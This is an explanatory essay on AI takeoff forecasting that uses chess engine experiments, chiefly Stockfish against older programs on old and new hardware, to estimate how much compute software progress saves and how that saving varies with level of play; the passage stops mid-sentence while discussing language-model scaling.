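# What twenty years of software progress at once would mean for the speed of AI takeoff

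## What does it mean to gain twenty years of software progress at once?

Programs improve both because they run on faster machines and because people write them better. Separating these two effects is useful for forecasting artificial intelligence, since chips and software improve for different reasons and may improve at different speeds. Chess is a convenient test case because people have written chess programs since the early 1950s, the rules have stayed the same, and the result of a game is clear.

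Suppose a chess project in the mid-1990s had chess software from twenty years later but only the hardware of its day. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI and then ran a nonprofit for AI alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend), estimated its advantage in the comments under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He wrote that the project could match the leading program, which he took to be the winner of the 1995 computer chess championship, while spending about 50 times less on computing. He added that the ratio would be "much more extreme" for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. His evidence came from a forum user called hippke, who had run a modern chess program on old hardware and then, at Christiano's request, did the reverse in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*.

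*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, an earlier post by Christiano, offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for such experiments. He said he wanted to understand "the dynamics of the singularity", the point at which humans would lose control of the pace of AI progress, and for that he needed to know how easy it is to improve software. He granted that chess is not the most relevant domain to future AI, but it has an unusually long history and an unusually clear measure of success.

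He drew a lesson from the 50-fold figure about takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from substantial but partial ability to matching and then far exceeding people. One yardstick mentioned in Yudkowsky's essay is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over a single year. If it does, people have some years of visibly rapid change before the most extreme change arrives.

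### What a compute saving is

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a program performs. A chess program uses compute to choose a move, largely by looking ahead through possible continuations. A language model uses it in training, when it learns from data, and whenever it runs. Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Software progress happens when better algorithms, data or training methods reduce the compute that a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The compute saving is the factor by which the required compute falls. Christiano's saving is 50, or about 1.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

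Performance needs a scale as well. Chess has the Elo rating, in which the difference between two players predicts their score against each other. A player who is D points ahead can expect this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A chess player rated 100 points above an opponent scores about 64 per cent on average, and one rated 400 points above scores about 91 per cent. Human ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest on record in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Programs have gone well past that. Stockfish 14 was rated 3745 on the list that hippke consulted, although programs on that list play only one another, so its rating is not exactly comparable to a human one.

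A compute saving can be interpreted in two ways. In a hypothetical example, an old program uses 100 units of compute on each move and has a rating of 2400. Each doubling of its compute adds 60 points. New software then has a compute saving of 50.

The owner can keep the rating at 2400 and cut the compute from 100 units to 2, or keep using 100 units and have the new program play as well as the old one would with 5,000. A factor of 50 is about 5.6 doublings, so the rating rises by about 340 points, to 2740. If the two programs played each other on equal machines, the new one would score about 88 percent of the points.

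The 5,000 units in the example are effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the factor by which software has reduced the compute needed since a chosen base year. Forecasters use it to put chips and software on one scale. In a newsletter post on software progress, the research organisation Epoch AI explains the idea for AI models with a line that plots capability against training compute. Better software moves the line to the left by that factor, so a developer can reach the old capability with less compute or a higher capability with the same compute.

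Converting a saving in compute into a gain in performance requires knowing how much performance improves with more compute. If a doubling of compute had been worth 20 rating points in the example, the same fiftyfold saving would have raised the rating by about 113 points, and the new program would have scored only about 66 per cent. Needing fifty times less compute therefore may or may not be a crushing advantage. The example also assumes that the saving is fiftyfold at every level of play. Epoch AI flags this sort of assumption as an oversimplification in its own diagram, and Christiano himself did not think it held for chess.

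### The dispute over hardware and software

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published his essay on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2021. The essay uses imaginary conversations to criticise biology-based forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The forecasters estimate how much compute a brain uses, or how much it would take to train something comparable, and expect AGI around the year that much becomes available. Yudkowsky begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book he reads as predicting AGI in about 2010, though Christiano thought this reading uncharitable. He then turns to Ajeya Cotra's report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The report is about transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work people now do, or that changes the world as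 deeply as if it did. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10 per cent chance of such AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

Yudkowsky objects that the date AGI arrives depends on three things, and the forecasters can graph only one of them. Computing power over time is easy to plot, but the growth of knowledge about cognition and algorithms is much harder to quantify, and almost nobody can say how much compute AGI would take at any given state of that knowledge. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argues that the hardware needed for AGI falls as knowledge grows, while the hardware available rises, until at some point the two lines cross. Forecasters who can plot only the available hardware can't tell when that will happen.

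Cotra's model did allow for software progress, assuming that the compute needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky thought this was far too slow. He argued that it would make software only about 50 times more efficient than when the deep-learning revolution began, so anyone using the older techniques with 50 times the compute should be able to match any result from 2021. He evidently thought this absurd. In his essay, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy denies that the model implies it. Yudkowsky's 50 and Christiano's 50 come from separate calculations, but they raise the same difficulty, which is that a reasonable-looking saving in compute can seem ridiculous when restated as the extra compute older software would need to get the same results.

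In the comments, Carl Shulman, who has long written on AI forecasting, defended the attention to hardware. He wrote that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour in AI had grown by only a few. In his view, studies that try to separate the contributions, including the chess experiments, tended to find that hardware accounted for more of the progress. He proposed giving compute "pride of place" while still considering labour and time.

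Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, did not see how this followed. She argued that the amount of research labour determines how fast algorithms improve, so even a constant number of researchers would keep producing better ones. As one test of Shulman's claim, she asked whether a chatbot like Eliza, the 1960s program that answered from simple scripts, could compete with the language model GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu replied that each algorithm has a range within which more compute helps it, and that newer algorithms mostly extend that range. On that view, hardware could account for most of the progress even if, as Kosoy implied, no amount of it would have made Eliza competitive with GPT-3.

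Charlie Steiner pointed out that a fixed chess program needs exponentially more compute for ever smaller gains in Elo, so a steep fall in the price of compute does not establish that hardware caused most of the improvement in chess. He argued that, for all anyone knew, better software could change the compute that AGI requires by more than 20 orders of magnitude, with much less predictable effects than hardware progress. Shulman answered that new algorithms also do badly on old hardware, which suggests that programmers are partly adapting their software to bigger machines. Steiner disagreed, saying that modern Stockfish beats historical programs on equal resources, except on computers too old to have the memory to load it.

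In a reply to Steiner, Christiano said that modern software would have cut the cost of winning in 1995 by about 50 times, and modern hardware by far more than 1,000 times, so software looked several times less important at that level of play. He added that the reverse is true for the playing strength of 2015, because old programs basically cannot reach it. His comment therefore gives both Shulman and Steiner some support. The 50-fold figure measures only how much software contributed. It would be the same whether the saving came overnight from a single discovery or built up over two decades, so it cannot settle Yudkowsky's complaint about predictability.

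### Three questions in one phrase

"Twenty years of progress" combines three questions: how large the saving is, whether one project could get it alone and suddenly, and whether progress itself could speed up. The answers are largely independent. Someone might expect a modest saving that arrives gradually under human researchers, and still predict a fast takeoff because machines will soon do the research. Someone else might expect enormous savings that spread through the industry too evenly for any project to pull ahead.

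What the time traveller can do depends on how much compute the software saves. If twenty years of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 50, a rival with 50 times the compute can match the time traveller, and the outcome depends on money and chips. If the factor is a million, no rival can buy enough compute to catch up. For takeoff, the size of the saving also determines how far AI could advance on existing chips. A large saving might take a system from partial ability to well beyond human ability without any new data centres, while a small one might only make the same system cheaper to run.

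The thought experiment departs furthest from the history of chess in giving one team the whole twenty years' saving at once while the others get none. Real chess programmers made their progress in steps. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware, and treats the rise in the best program's Elo as a straight line. It measures a discontinuity, or jump above the earlier trend, in years of progress at the past rate. It found no jump of ten years or more, and one of four years, in 2008, which is a fifth the size of the time traveller's.

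This is decent evidence against sudden leaps in chess, but weaker evidence about AI in general, because a smooth record in one board game does not settle whether a much better algorithm for general reasoning lies within reach. To keep its advantage, a project that found one would also have to stop others from reproducing it. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* recalls that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories likewise followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. However, Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers can make up for a ten-fold difference in compute. If gains spread this quickly, several projects would go through takeoff at about the same time. Otherwise, most of it could happen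 inside one organisation before competitors or governments had time to react.

The chess project in the story receives twenty years of results without doing twenty years of work. A real project might reach a similar position by doing the work very fast, if AI systems took over the research. Better software would make those systems smarter or more numerous, and they would then improve the software further. A software intelligence explosion is this kind of accelerating progress with a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI reads earlier analyses as showing that it is plausible but uncertain. Twenty years of progress here means the progress that took human researchers twenty years, so researchers who worked ten times as fast would make it in two years if nothing else held them up.

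Kosoy's point about labour matters more here than it did in the argument over forecasts. If research labour sets the rate at which software improves, a sudden increase in labour raises that rate by an amount that depends on how hard the next improvement is to find. In chess, Christiano noted that software had contributed less than hardware at the 1995 level, even though investment in software had grown much faster. A 50-fold saving that took a rapidly growing effort is stronger evidence against a runaway process than the same saving from a handful of programmers would be.

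## How much less compute would a chess program need?

Christiano's factor of 50 answers one of two questions he put to chess programmers in July 2021. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he traced the rise in playing strength to better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Adaptation is the hardest to measure, because a program written for a fast machine may get little from its most sophisticated features on a slow one. Christiano wanted to separate out its effect so that he could extrapolate the gain from better software alone to a period of massive investment in research.

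### Christiano's two matches

Christiano's design takes a leading chess program from each of two periods far apart in time, along with the kind of machine each was written for. In the old-hardware match, the old program runs on its own machine, and the tester cuts the new program's compute until the two play equally well. In the new-hardware match, the new program runs on its own machine, and the tester raises the old program's compute until it plays as well as the new one. Christiano imagined that the new program might need only 1 per cent of the old machine's compute in the first match, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new machine's compute in the second.

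The old-hardware match measures improvement at the task the old programmers were working on, so it is closest to the time traveller's situation. It may understate what programmers could have achieved, since hardly anyone has spent the intervening years improving chess on slow computers. The new-hardware match also counts adaptation to new hardware, because the old program has to run at a scale nobody designed it for. Christiano expected the usual measures of software progress to fall between the two results.

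As controls, he also asked that the new program have only as much memory as the old machine, and that a third program serve as a reference in case the particular pairing of the two contestants skewed the result. He preferred to leave out any knowledge produced with more compute than would have been available to the old project. One example is endgame tables, which store the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. The tables for seven pieces take up 140 terabytes. Another is learned evaluation, in which a neural network trained on a huge number of positions judges which side is better off.

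If the time traveller brought such things along, part of the advantage would come from computation already done on modern hardware, and the experiment would overstate what human research had achieved. The amount of that computation is now very large. The release note for version 18 of Stockfish, the strongest open-source chess program of recent years, mentions training on over 100 billion positions that another neural program had evaluated. Stockfish has used a neural network by default since version 12, in 2020. Christiano therefore based his estimate on Stockfish 8, from 2016, which used hand-written evaluation rules.

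### Slowing Stockfish down

hippke had already done a version of the old-hardware match when Christiano posted his request. In tests he ran in 2019 and published in August 2020, Stockfish 8 played about 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and older programs. He slowed Stockfish by limiting how many positions it could search, then converted the limits into MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and matched those to each year's processors.

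Stockfish 8 reached 2850 Elo, roughly Kasparov's rating, at about 68 MIPS. A desktop computer with a 100 MHz Intel 486 chip, released in 1994, runs at about 70. On this estimate, a home computer with modern software could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did, and the gap in compute between modern software and software of the time was two or three orders of magnitude at its widest. The gap was narrower on the slower machines of the 386 era. hippke's explanation was that no algorithm can do much on very slow hardware.

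Christiano said he would probably pay $1,000 for this work and listed what it lacked: the new-hardware match, the raw data, and stricter controls for memory and endgame tables. hippke answered with *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), which redid the experiment in a form that others could repeat. He started from an independent rating list on which Stockfish 8 had 3302 points when playing 40 moves in 15 minutes on a 2.4 GHz AMD processor. That allows 22.5 seconds a move, or about 17.5 million positions. He then made the program play against itself with half the time, halved the time again, and added up the losses. Every second step of his ladder looks like this:

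| Positions searched per move | Elo of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 |
| 4,369,000 | 3268 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 |
| 273,000 | 3030 |
| 68,300 | 2802 |
| 17,100 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

The first halving of compute lowered the program's rating by 14 points and the last by 335. The drops in between are uneven, as hippke acknowledged, even though he raised the number of games from 100 to 1,000 for the lower half of the ladder.

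Interpolating in the table shows that Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 positions a move to play at 2850, Kasparov's level. hippke now dated the first ordinary computer that could search that many to 1997 instead of 1994. Contemporary programs on home computers reached that level around 2006, so he still found a gap of about ten years. The dates are less certain than the compute ratios, because he fixed them mainly by assuming speeds of 200,000 positions a second in 2000 and 100 million in the early 2020s. He warned that the speeds for other years could be off by a factor of a few. In one of his own benchmarks, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searches 6,200 positions a second, or 140,000 in 22.5 seconds, which is more than Stockfish 8 needs to play at 2850.

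### Where the factor of 50 comes from

For his own estimate, Christiano compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the 1995 champion. He used graphs from hippke, but neither man had published a summary of them. hippke's other measurements allow a rough check if Rebel 6, another strong commercial program of that generation, stands in for Fritz. hippke gives Rebel 6 a rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium.

1. According to the ladder, Stockfish 8 plays at 2415 when it searches about 16,000 positions a move.
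2. The 75 MHz Pentium searched 6,200 positions a second with Stockfish 8. hippke also cites a 150 MHz Pentium that managed only 5,600 with Stockfish 9. Scaled to 90 MHz, these benchmarks imply between 3,400 and 7,400 positions a second.
3. At three minutes a move, the traditional tournament pace, the 90 MHz machine would therefore search between 610,000 and 1.34 million positions with Stockfish.
4. Dividing by 16,000 gives a compute saving of between 39 and 85.

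Christiano's figure of 50 is well within that range. An error of 100 points in Rebel's rating would widen the range to between about 30 and 120. The effect is small because Stockfish at this level loses about 200 points each time its compute is halved, so an error in Elo causes only a small error in compute. The time control matters more. If Rebel had earned its rating at 22.5 seconds a move, the saving would be only a factor of 5 to 11, and Christiano was unsure what time controls the 1995 championship used.

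A reduction by a factor of S over n years averages a factor of S^(1/n) a year. The compute needed to play like the 1995 champion fell fiftyfold over twenty years, or by a factor of about 1.2 a year, so it halved about every three and a half years.

### An old program on a new machine

For the new-hardware match, hippke needed an old program that modern testing software could operate. He writes in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* that this ruled out Fritz versions from before 2001, which used a private interface. He chose Rebel 6, whose author had converted it to the current interface standard. Rebel lost all 1,000 games it played against Stockfish overnight, with equal time on a modern computer.

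That result shows clearly which program is stronger but is nearly useless for measuring a ratio, since a player who never scores could be behind by any large amount. By the usual Elo formula, a gap of 1,100 points would have given Rebel about three draws in 1,000 games. The gap was therefore probably at least that large, even though Rebel ran on hardware far faster than its programmers had known. hippke estimated that getting ten draws would take 15 days of computing on one processor core. He was on holiday without a good computer, and asked whether someone else would run it.

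He did complete a match over a shorter span, between Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute (range 30 to 35) to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, the speed of a good home processor costing less than $1,000 rose about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million positions a second. By this measure software gained four times as much as hardware, whereas in Christiano's comparison at the 1995 level hardware gained far more.

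A 32-fold reduction in compute over eight years is a factor of about 1.5 a year, or a halving every 1.6 years. If software had improved at that pace for two decades, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 5,800, more than a hundred times Christiano's figure.

There are good reasons not to replace 50 with 5,800. The two Stockfish versions played on new hardware, so the result includes adaptation to faster machines as well as better software. Stockfish 13 also has the neural network that Christiano wanted to exclude, and nobody has shown how much of the factor of 32 is due to it. hippke tested only blitz games of 30 seconds or less, and although he strongly assumed that longer games would give the same answer, he asked others to check. There is also a small discrepancy in his sample command, which starts Stockfish 14 instead of 13. Finally, eight years from a large open-source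 project's most productive period may be a poor guide to the twelve years before them.

### Why Deep Blue gives a much larger ratio

Christiano expected a far greater compute saving against Deep Blue than against Fritz. Deep Blue combined 30 general-purpose processors, running at 120 MHz, with 480 chips that IBM had designed only for chess. IBM put its speed at about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. hippke places its strength at 2900 Elo, which he calls a bit arbitrary because it rests on a narrow win over Kasparov, who was rated 2860. Stockfish 8 plays at that level with about 100,000 positions a move, so the compute saving, counted in positions, is a factor of 360,000.

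Deep Blue owed its strength mainly to this enormous search, and search has diminishing returns. It used vastly more computing than Fritz for a few hundred extra rating points, which better software can supply with little extra computing. Newer software will therefore always look better when compared with the most compute-intensive machine of the period than when compared with an efficient desktop program.

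The special chips also make 360,000 hard to interpret. They generated moves and evaluated positions directly in their circuits, so each position took much less compute than it would on a general-purpose processor, and counting positions doesn't give a fair comparison of compute. An alternative is to estimate how many ordinary machines could have replaced Deep Blue. Coding Horror's *Chess*, a programmer's blog post, cites an estimate from January 2006 that matching Deep Blue would take 24 computers, each with two dual-core 2.2 GHz AMD Opteron processors. hippke measured Stockfish 8 at 721,000 positions a second on an AMD chip of the same clock speed. At that speed per core, the 96 cores would search over 12 billion positions in three minutes if they worked together without loss, about 125,000 times what Stockfish needs. But the 2006 estimate seems to have matched Deep Blue's raw speed, so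 it probably has the same problem.

Ignoring the chess chips gives a much lower figure. Stockfish could not have used them, because their algorithm was fixed in silicon. Suppose one of Deep Blue's 30 general-purpose processors ran Stockfish about as efficiently per cycle as the Pentiums did. It would search 0.8 to 1.8 million positions in three minutes, which is 8 to 18 times what 2900 Elo requires. Stockfish could then have matched Deep Blue with 240 to 540 times less compute, not counting the chips. The Deep Blue ratio may therefore be a few hundred or a few hundred thousand, depending on how the chips are counted, but both are well above 50.

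### Weak points in the measurements

Christiano worried most about memory. Chess programs keep a large table of positions they have already examined to avoid examining them again, and modern programs rely on bigger tables. In his 2020 experiment, hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory at every speed, which he admitted was almost unheard of on a 486. He argued that this hardly mattered because the table's size changes Stockfish's strength by only a few points.

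Memory speed and other factors that MIPS ratings don't measure may matter more. From hippke's figures, a 150 MHz Pentium searches about 20 positions per million instructions, while an AMD Ryzen 1800 searches about 47. Old machines therefore run Stockfish less than half as fast as you would expect from their MIPS ratings, and the claim about the 1994 desktop is too generous by about a factor of two. The reconstruction of the 50 avoids this error by using positions per second measured on Pentiums, though those measurements differ by a similar factor.

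Playing a program against other versions of itself exaggerates differences in strength. Stockfish 13 is 631 points above Stockfish 3 in the project's internal tests but only 379 points above it on a list that includes many other programs. hippke's ladder consists of such games, so Stockfish may lose less strength when slowed than the table shows. It could then match the 1995 champion with even fewer positions, which would make 50 an underestimate. But in his 2020 run, which used older programs for calibration, ten halvings lowered the rating by 848 points, close to the 863 in the later ladder, so the bias is probably too small to overturn the result.

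The ladder began with 90-second games on a fast computer, which hippke treated as equivalent to longer games on a slower one. Stockfish's developers also use very short games, because they have to play thousands to find out whether a change helps. In *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, where bob and syzygy argued about what hardware had contributed, syzygy said this practice had tuned modern programs perfectly for tournament games on machines from 20 years earlier. If he was right, the match on old hardware is less unfair to new programs than Christiano feared.

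The same habit also undermines his attempt to exclude modern compute. Stockfish 8 has no neural network, but its developers chose some of its settings by playing more test games than anyone could have run in 1995. No published experiment estimates how much of the factor of 50 comes from those games. On the other hand, hippke thought that adapting Stockfish 8 to old processors, instead of running it unchanged, might gain a further factor of a few.

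### Later matches

The largest handicap in any published match comes from a thread on the chess forum TalkChess, *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (Drost, 2020). Drost was preparing to test Stockfish, limited to about 18,000 positions a move, against emulated chess computers of the 1980s and 1990s. Roman Zhukov then posted a bigger experiment in the same thread. He matched Fruit 2.1, among the best programs available in 2005, against a development version of Stockfish from 29 April 2020, shortly before the project adopted neural networks.

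Fruit had 140 minutes a game plus 40 seconds a move, while Stockfish had 8 seconds plus 0.04, so Fruit had at least 1,000 times as much time. Fruit searched 275 million positions a move and Stockfish searched 187,000. Over 100 games, Stockfish won 52, drew 37 and lost 11, a lead of 151 Elo points. Spread over three minutes a move, Stockfish's search comes to about 1,000 positions a second. Zhukov compared this with Chess 4, which searched about 700 a second on a CDC 6600 mainframe in 1975.

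The match is well documented for a forum experiment. Zhukov gave the processor, both programs' settings, the starting positions, the memory allowances and the average number of positions searched. With 100 games, the statistical margin on the 151 points is about 55 either way, so chance does not explain who won. Stockfish also had less memory, with a table of 8 megabytes against Fruit's 256. But one tester ran the match over five days, and nobody seems to have repeated it independently.

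A 1,000-fold saving is a lower bound, because Stockfish beat Fruit rather than just matching it. *time odds matches* (2021), which had programs play copies of themselves with more time, found that Fruit gained between 112 and 124 points each time its thinking time doubled. At that rate, Fruit would have needed more than double its time to catch Stockfish. The gains might well have been smaller in this case, since Zhukov had already given Fruit 157 seconds a move and those experiments stopped at 16.

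Five years later, Czub, syzygy and Kaan (2025) discussed the match in *The future of computer chess*, debating whether chess software had improved or had merely taken advantage of better machines. Christopher Whittington, a veteran chess programmer, argued that most of the progress depended on larger memories and faster processors. He pointed to techniques that gather knowledge about a position during the first milliseconds of a search, which a slow computer could not have used. As a fairer test, he suggested limiting a modern program's tables to 64 kilobytes of memory.

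The forum user syzygy replied that his computer had 2 gigabytes of memory in 2005 and that 512 megabytes would be more than enough for Stockfish as it was before it used neural networks. He estimated that a single processor core had become less than ten times faster between 2005 and 2020. If so, Fruit was playing with less than ten times the compute that its users had in 2005, which makes Zhukov's experiment nearly an old-hardware match. I find syzygy's answer persuasive for 2005, but it hardly applies to the 8-bit chess computers of the 1980s, which some of the others had in mind.

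Small programs offer some evidence on memory too. In another part of the same discussion (Zhukov and syzygy, 2025), one participant was a programmer who had fit a neural evaluation into 320 kilobytes of memory. Zhukov mentioned ice4, a 4,096-byte program rated 3151 on a modern machine. Ice4 shows that strong play no longer requires a large body of stored chess knowledge, but it does not meet Whittington's test, because a program's length is not the memory it uses while running. Zhukov also quoted an estimate that Stockfish 17.1 would surpass the best humans at around 100 positions a second, with the caveat that a computer that slow, perhaps a 286, could not hold the neural network.

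More recent matches all involve such networks. Kovaci's *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* reported in April 2026 that Stockfish 18 had beaten Houdini 6.03 by 65.5 points to 34.5, although Houdini had 15 minutes a game and Stockfish 9 seconds. Kovaci concluded that extra time could no longer make up for an old program's weaknesses, but his follow-up suggests otherwise. With the same hundredfold advantage, Houdini scored 49.5 per cent over 800 games against twenty modern programs. Because that score is almost even, it implies that the average program in that field needs about a hundredth of Houdini's compute to play as well.

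Another forum member objected that Houdini 6 was an illegal derivative of Stockfish. That matters little for the ratio, but it means the match compares two stages of much the same design. *Stockfish 1 with 12 threads and 2 hours vs Stockfish 17.1* (2025) adds almost no evidence because it covers a single game, which the old version lost despite having 120 times as long to think.

The yearly rates in the table are simple averages. The one for Houdini counts about eight years from its release in 2017.

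| Comparison | Years apart | Compute saving | Factor per year | Neural network in the newer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz and Stockfish 8 | about 20 | about 50 | 1.2 | no |
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | 8 | about 32 | 1.5 | yes |
| Fruit 2.1 and Stockfish of April 2020 | 15 | over 1,000 | at least 1.6 | no |
| Houdini 6.03 and twenty modern programs | about 8 | about 100 | 1.8 | most or all |

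Neural networks can't fully explain why the later rates are higher, because the Fruit match involved none. Neither can adaptation to modern hardware, if Fruit really had less than ten times its original compute. Part of the difference may be that chess programmers made faster progress after 2005, when Fruit's code became public and others could build on it. Part of it comes from the machines, since new software had a much smaller advantage on a 1995 Pentium than on a 2005 desktop. A factor of 50, give or take a factor of two or three, is therefore a reasonable estimate for a project that arrives in 1995 and competes with Fritz. For one that arrives in 2005 and competes with Fruit, even fifteen years of software progress would be worth at least twenty times more.

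## Why does the saving depend on the level of performance?

Christiano's factor of 50 applies only to the 1995 champion's level of play. He told Steiner that hardware looks like the main source of progress at that level, while software looks much more important at the 2015 level, which 1995 programs can hardly reach on any computer.

Rebel 6 earned its rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. On the same machine, Stockfish 8 could search between 610,000 and 1.34 million positions a move. At those speeds it rates roughly 3130 to 3210 on hippke's ladder, at least 700 points above Rebel. In the comments under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, hippke wrote that a doubling of compute adds about 300 points on very slow machines, about 70 in the range where programs normally operate, and about 30 above that range. At 70 points per doubling, Rebel would need ten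 doublings, or about 1,000 times the compute, to close the gap. Another commenter thought 70 was too high.

The time traveller therefore saves a factor of about 50 if he only matches the leader. If he uses the whole machine and the leader has to match him, the same software saves a factor of 1,000 or more.

Hardware also looks less important in hippke's comparison of two modern programs. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, he found that the eightfold gain in home computing speed between 2013 and 2021 added only 189 rating points to Stockfish 3. That is half of the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 on an independent rating list, and 30 per cent of the gap in the Stockfish project's own tests.

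### Parallel and diverging lines

On a graph with compute along the bottom, in factors of ten, and playing strength up the side, an old program and a new one each have a line. The compute saving at any strength is the horizontal distance between the two lines, so it is the same at every strength only if the lines are parallel.

In an invented example, the old program gains 200 points from every tenfold increase in compute. One new program also gains 200 points, but scores higher than the old one with the same compute. A second new program is no better than the old one at the lowest score, but gains 300 points from every tenfold increase. The table shows how much compute each program needs to reach a given score, in arbitrary units.

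| Rating | Old program | New program, parallel line | New program, steeper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2600 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 3200 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The first new program cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 at every rating. The second saves nothing at 2000, a factor of 10 at 2600 and a factor of 100 at 3200. Improvements like the second are scale-dependent gains, meaning that the compute saving grows with the compute used. A tester who measured only at 2600 would find a factor of 10 for both programs and could not tell which kind of improvement each one was.

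The old program's line might also flatten out. If it never gets past 2700, no amount of compute lets it play at 3200, and the saving at that level has no finite value. Christiano describes something close to this in his remark about the playing strength of 2015.

His proposed match on old hardware would measure the distance between the lines near the bottom of the graph, and the one on new hardware would measure it near the top. He guesses that the results would be 100 and 10,000, which assumes that the lines diverge.

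One reason to expect this in chess is that programmers test their ideas on the computers they have. A technique that takes time to set up and helps only in a deep search will seem worthwhile only on a fast machine. hippke reported a mild example in the same comments. Leela, a chess program built around a neural network, gained slightly more from extra compute than traditional programs did, and was weaker than they were when compute was scarce.

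### A range of compute for each algorithm

Mark Xu suggested, as a more general explanation, that each algorithm has its own useful range of compute, beyond which returns diminish steeply. In his account, old algorithms have fairly small ranges, and within them new algorithms perform about as well as the old ones. He illustrated this with a comparison he said he had not checked, between alpha-beta search, the classical method of looking ahead in chess, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program. He supposed that with little compute, switching to AlphaGo would help at most as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

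On this model, a new algorithm can convert compute into performance at a better rate, and it can keep improving with more compute beyond the point where older algorithms stall. Xu thought the second effect was one of the main ones. He agreed that the algorithms had "unlocked" the compute, but he counted the resulting performance mostly as hardware progress because he thought the new algorithm merely allows performance to keep rising with compute as it had before.

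Besides her question about Eliza and GPT-3, Kosoy asked whether alpha-beta search could match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in compute. She also asked whether support vector machines, an older technique for sorting data into classes, could recognise images as well as the best neural networks if given unlimited compute and the same training data. Xu's model allows the answer to be no in all three cases, because the older method would have left its useful range long before it matched the newer one.

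Kosoy found this interesting but pointed out that it relies on two assumptions. The first is that researchers find nearly the best algorithm for each amount of compute soon after that compute becomes available. The second is that performance rises smoothly with compute from one algorithm to the next. She called the second assumption "really suspicious", since there is no obvious reason why very different algorithms would lie on one curve.

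She then asked what it means to express future progress in the compute of a base year. Cotra's forecast starts from the compute that transformative AI would need with 2020 algorithms, and reduces it as algorithms improve. Xu thought the exchange rate between later compute and 2020 compute might follow a smooth trend. Kosoy replied that if 2020 algorithms stall, they could need an astronomical amount of compute to match a later algorithm. Another participant thought 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, and reported that Cotra gave this a 50 per cent chance.

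That reply assumes that the 2020 algorithms could reach very high levels of performance given enough compute. It may be right, but Kosoy's point about the definition stands. Effective compute is a clear measure only at levels of performance that the old software can reach, and chess programs of the 1990s suggest that twenty years of progress can take software beyond those levels.

### A toy formula for chess

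Someone replied to Christiano with a toy formula that captures his asymmetry while ignoring all the constants:

Elo = log(log(compute)) + time

Time represents the state of the software, which adds the same number of points every year. The double logarithm represents returns to compute that diminish very sharply. The reply then assumed that compute grows exponentially, so that log(compute) equals t, the time elapsed. The rating becomes log(t) + t, and it rises at a rate of

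1/t + 1

The first term comes from hardware and the second from software. At t = 0.5, hardware contributes twice as much as software. The contributions are equal at t = 1, and by t = 10 software contributes ten times as much as hardware. Hardware therefore contributes more early in the history of chess and software contributes more later, even though compute and software both follow steady trends throughout.

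The formula also shows how the compute saving behaves. Suppose the new software is d years ahead. The two programs play equally well when log(log(new compute)) + d equals log(log(old compute)). Solving for the new program's compute gives

new compute = (old compute)^(1/e^d)

If d is about 0.7 in the formula's units, e^d is 2 and the new program needs the square root of the old program's compute. It needs 10 units to match an opponent that uses 100, a tenfold saving, and 1,000 units to match one that uses a million, a thousandfold saving. The same software advantage therefore saves a larger factor of compute against a bigger machine, as Christiano said it would against Deep Blue.

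Real chess programs don't follow this formula closely. If compute means positions searched, the formula implies that the program in hippke's ladder would lose about twice as many points in the last halving as in the first, but it lost more than twenty times as many. The person who proposed the formula also had doubts about it and expected other problems to scale differently.

### Testing the idea on language models

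Xu cited graphs from 2020 to support his model. In them, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared two designs for language models. The older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can relate any two pieces of a passage directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes to see whether the transformer's compute saving changes with scale.

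They used the same web text for both and adjusted for each design separately the learning rate, which sets how far a model changes at each training step. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They scored the models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. To reach the loss of a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. To reach a lower loss, which took the transformer about 3 × 10^16 FLOP by Epoch AI's reading, the LSTM would need 26 times as much compute as the transformer.

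Each design follows a curve of the form

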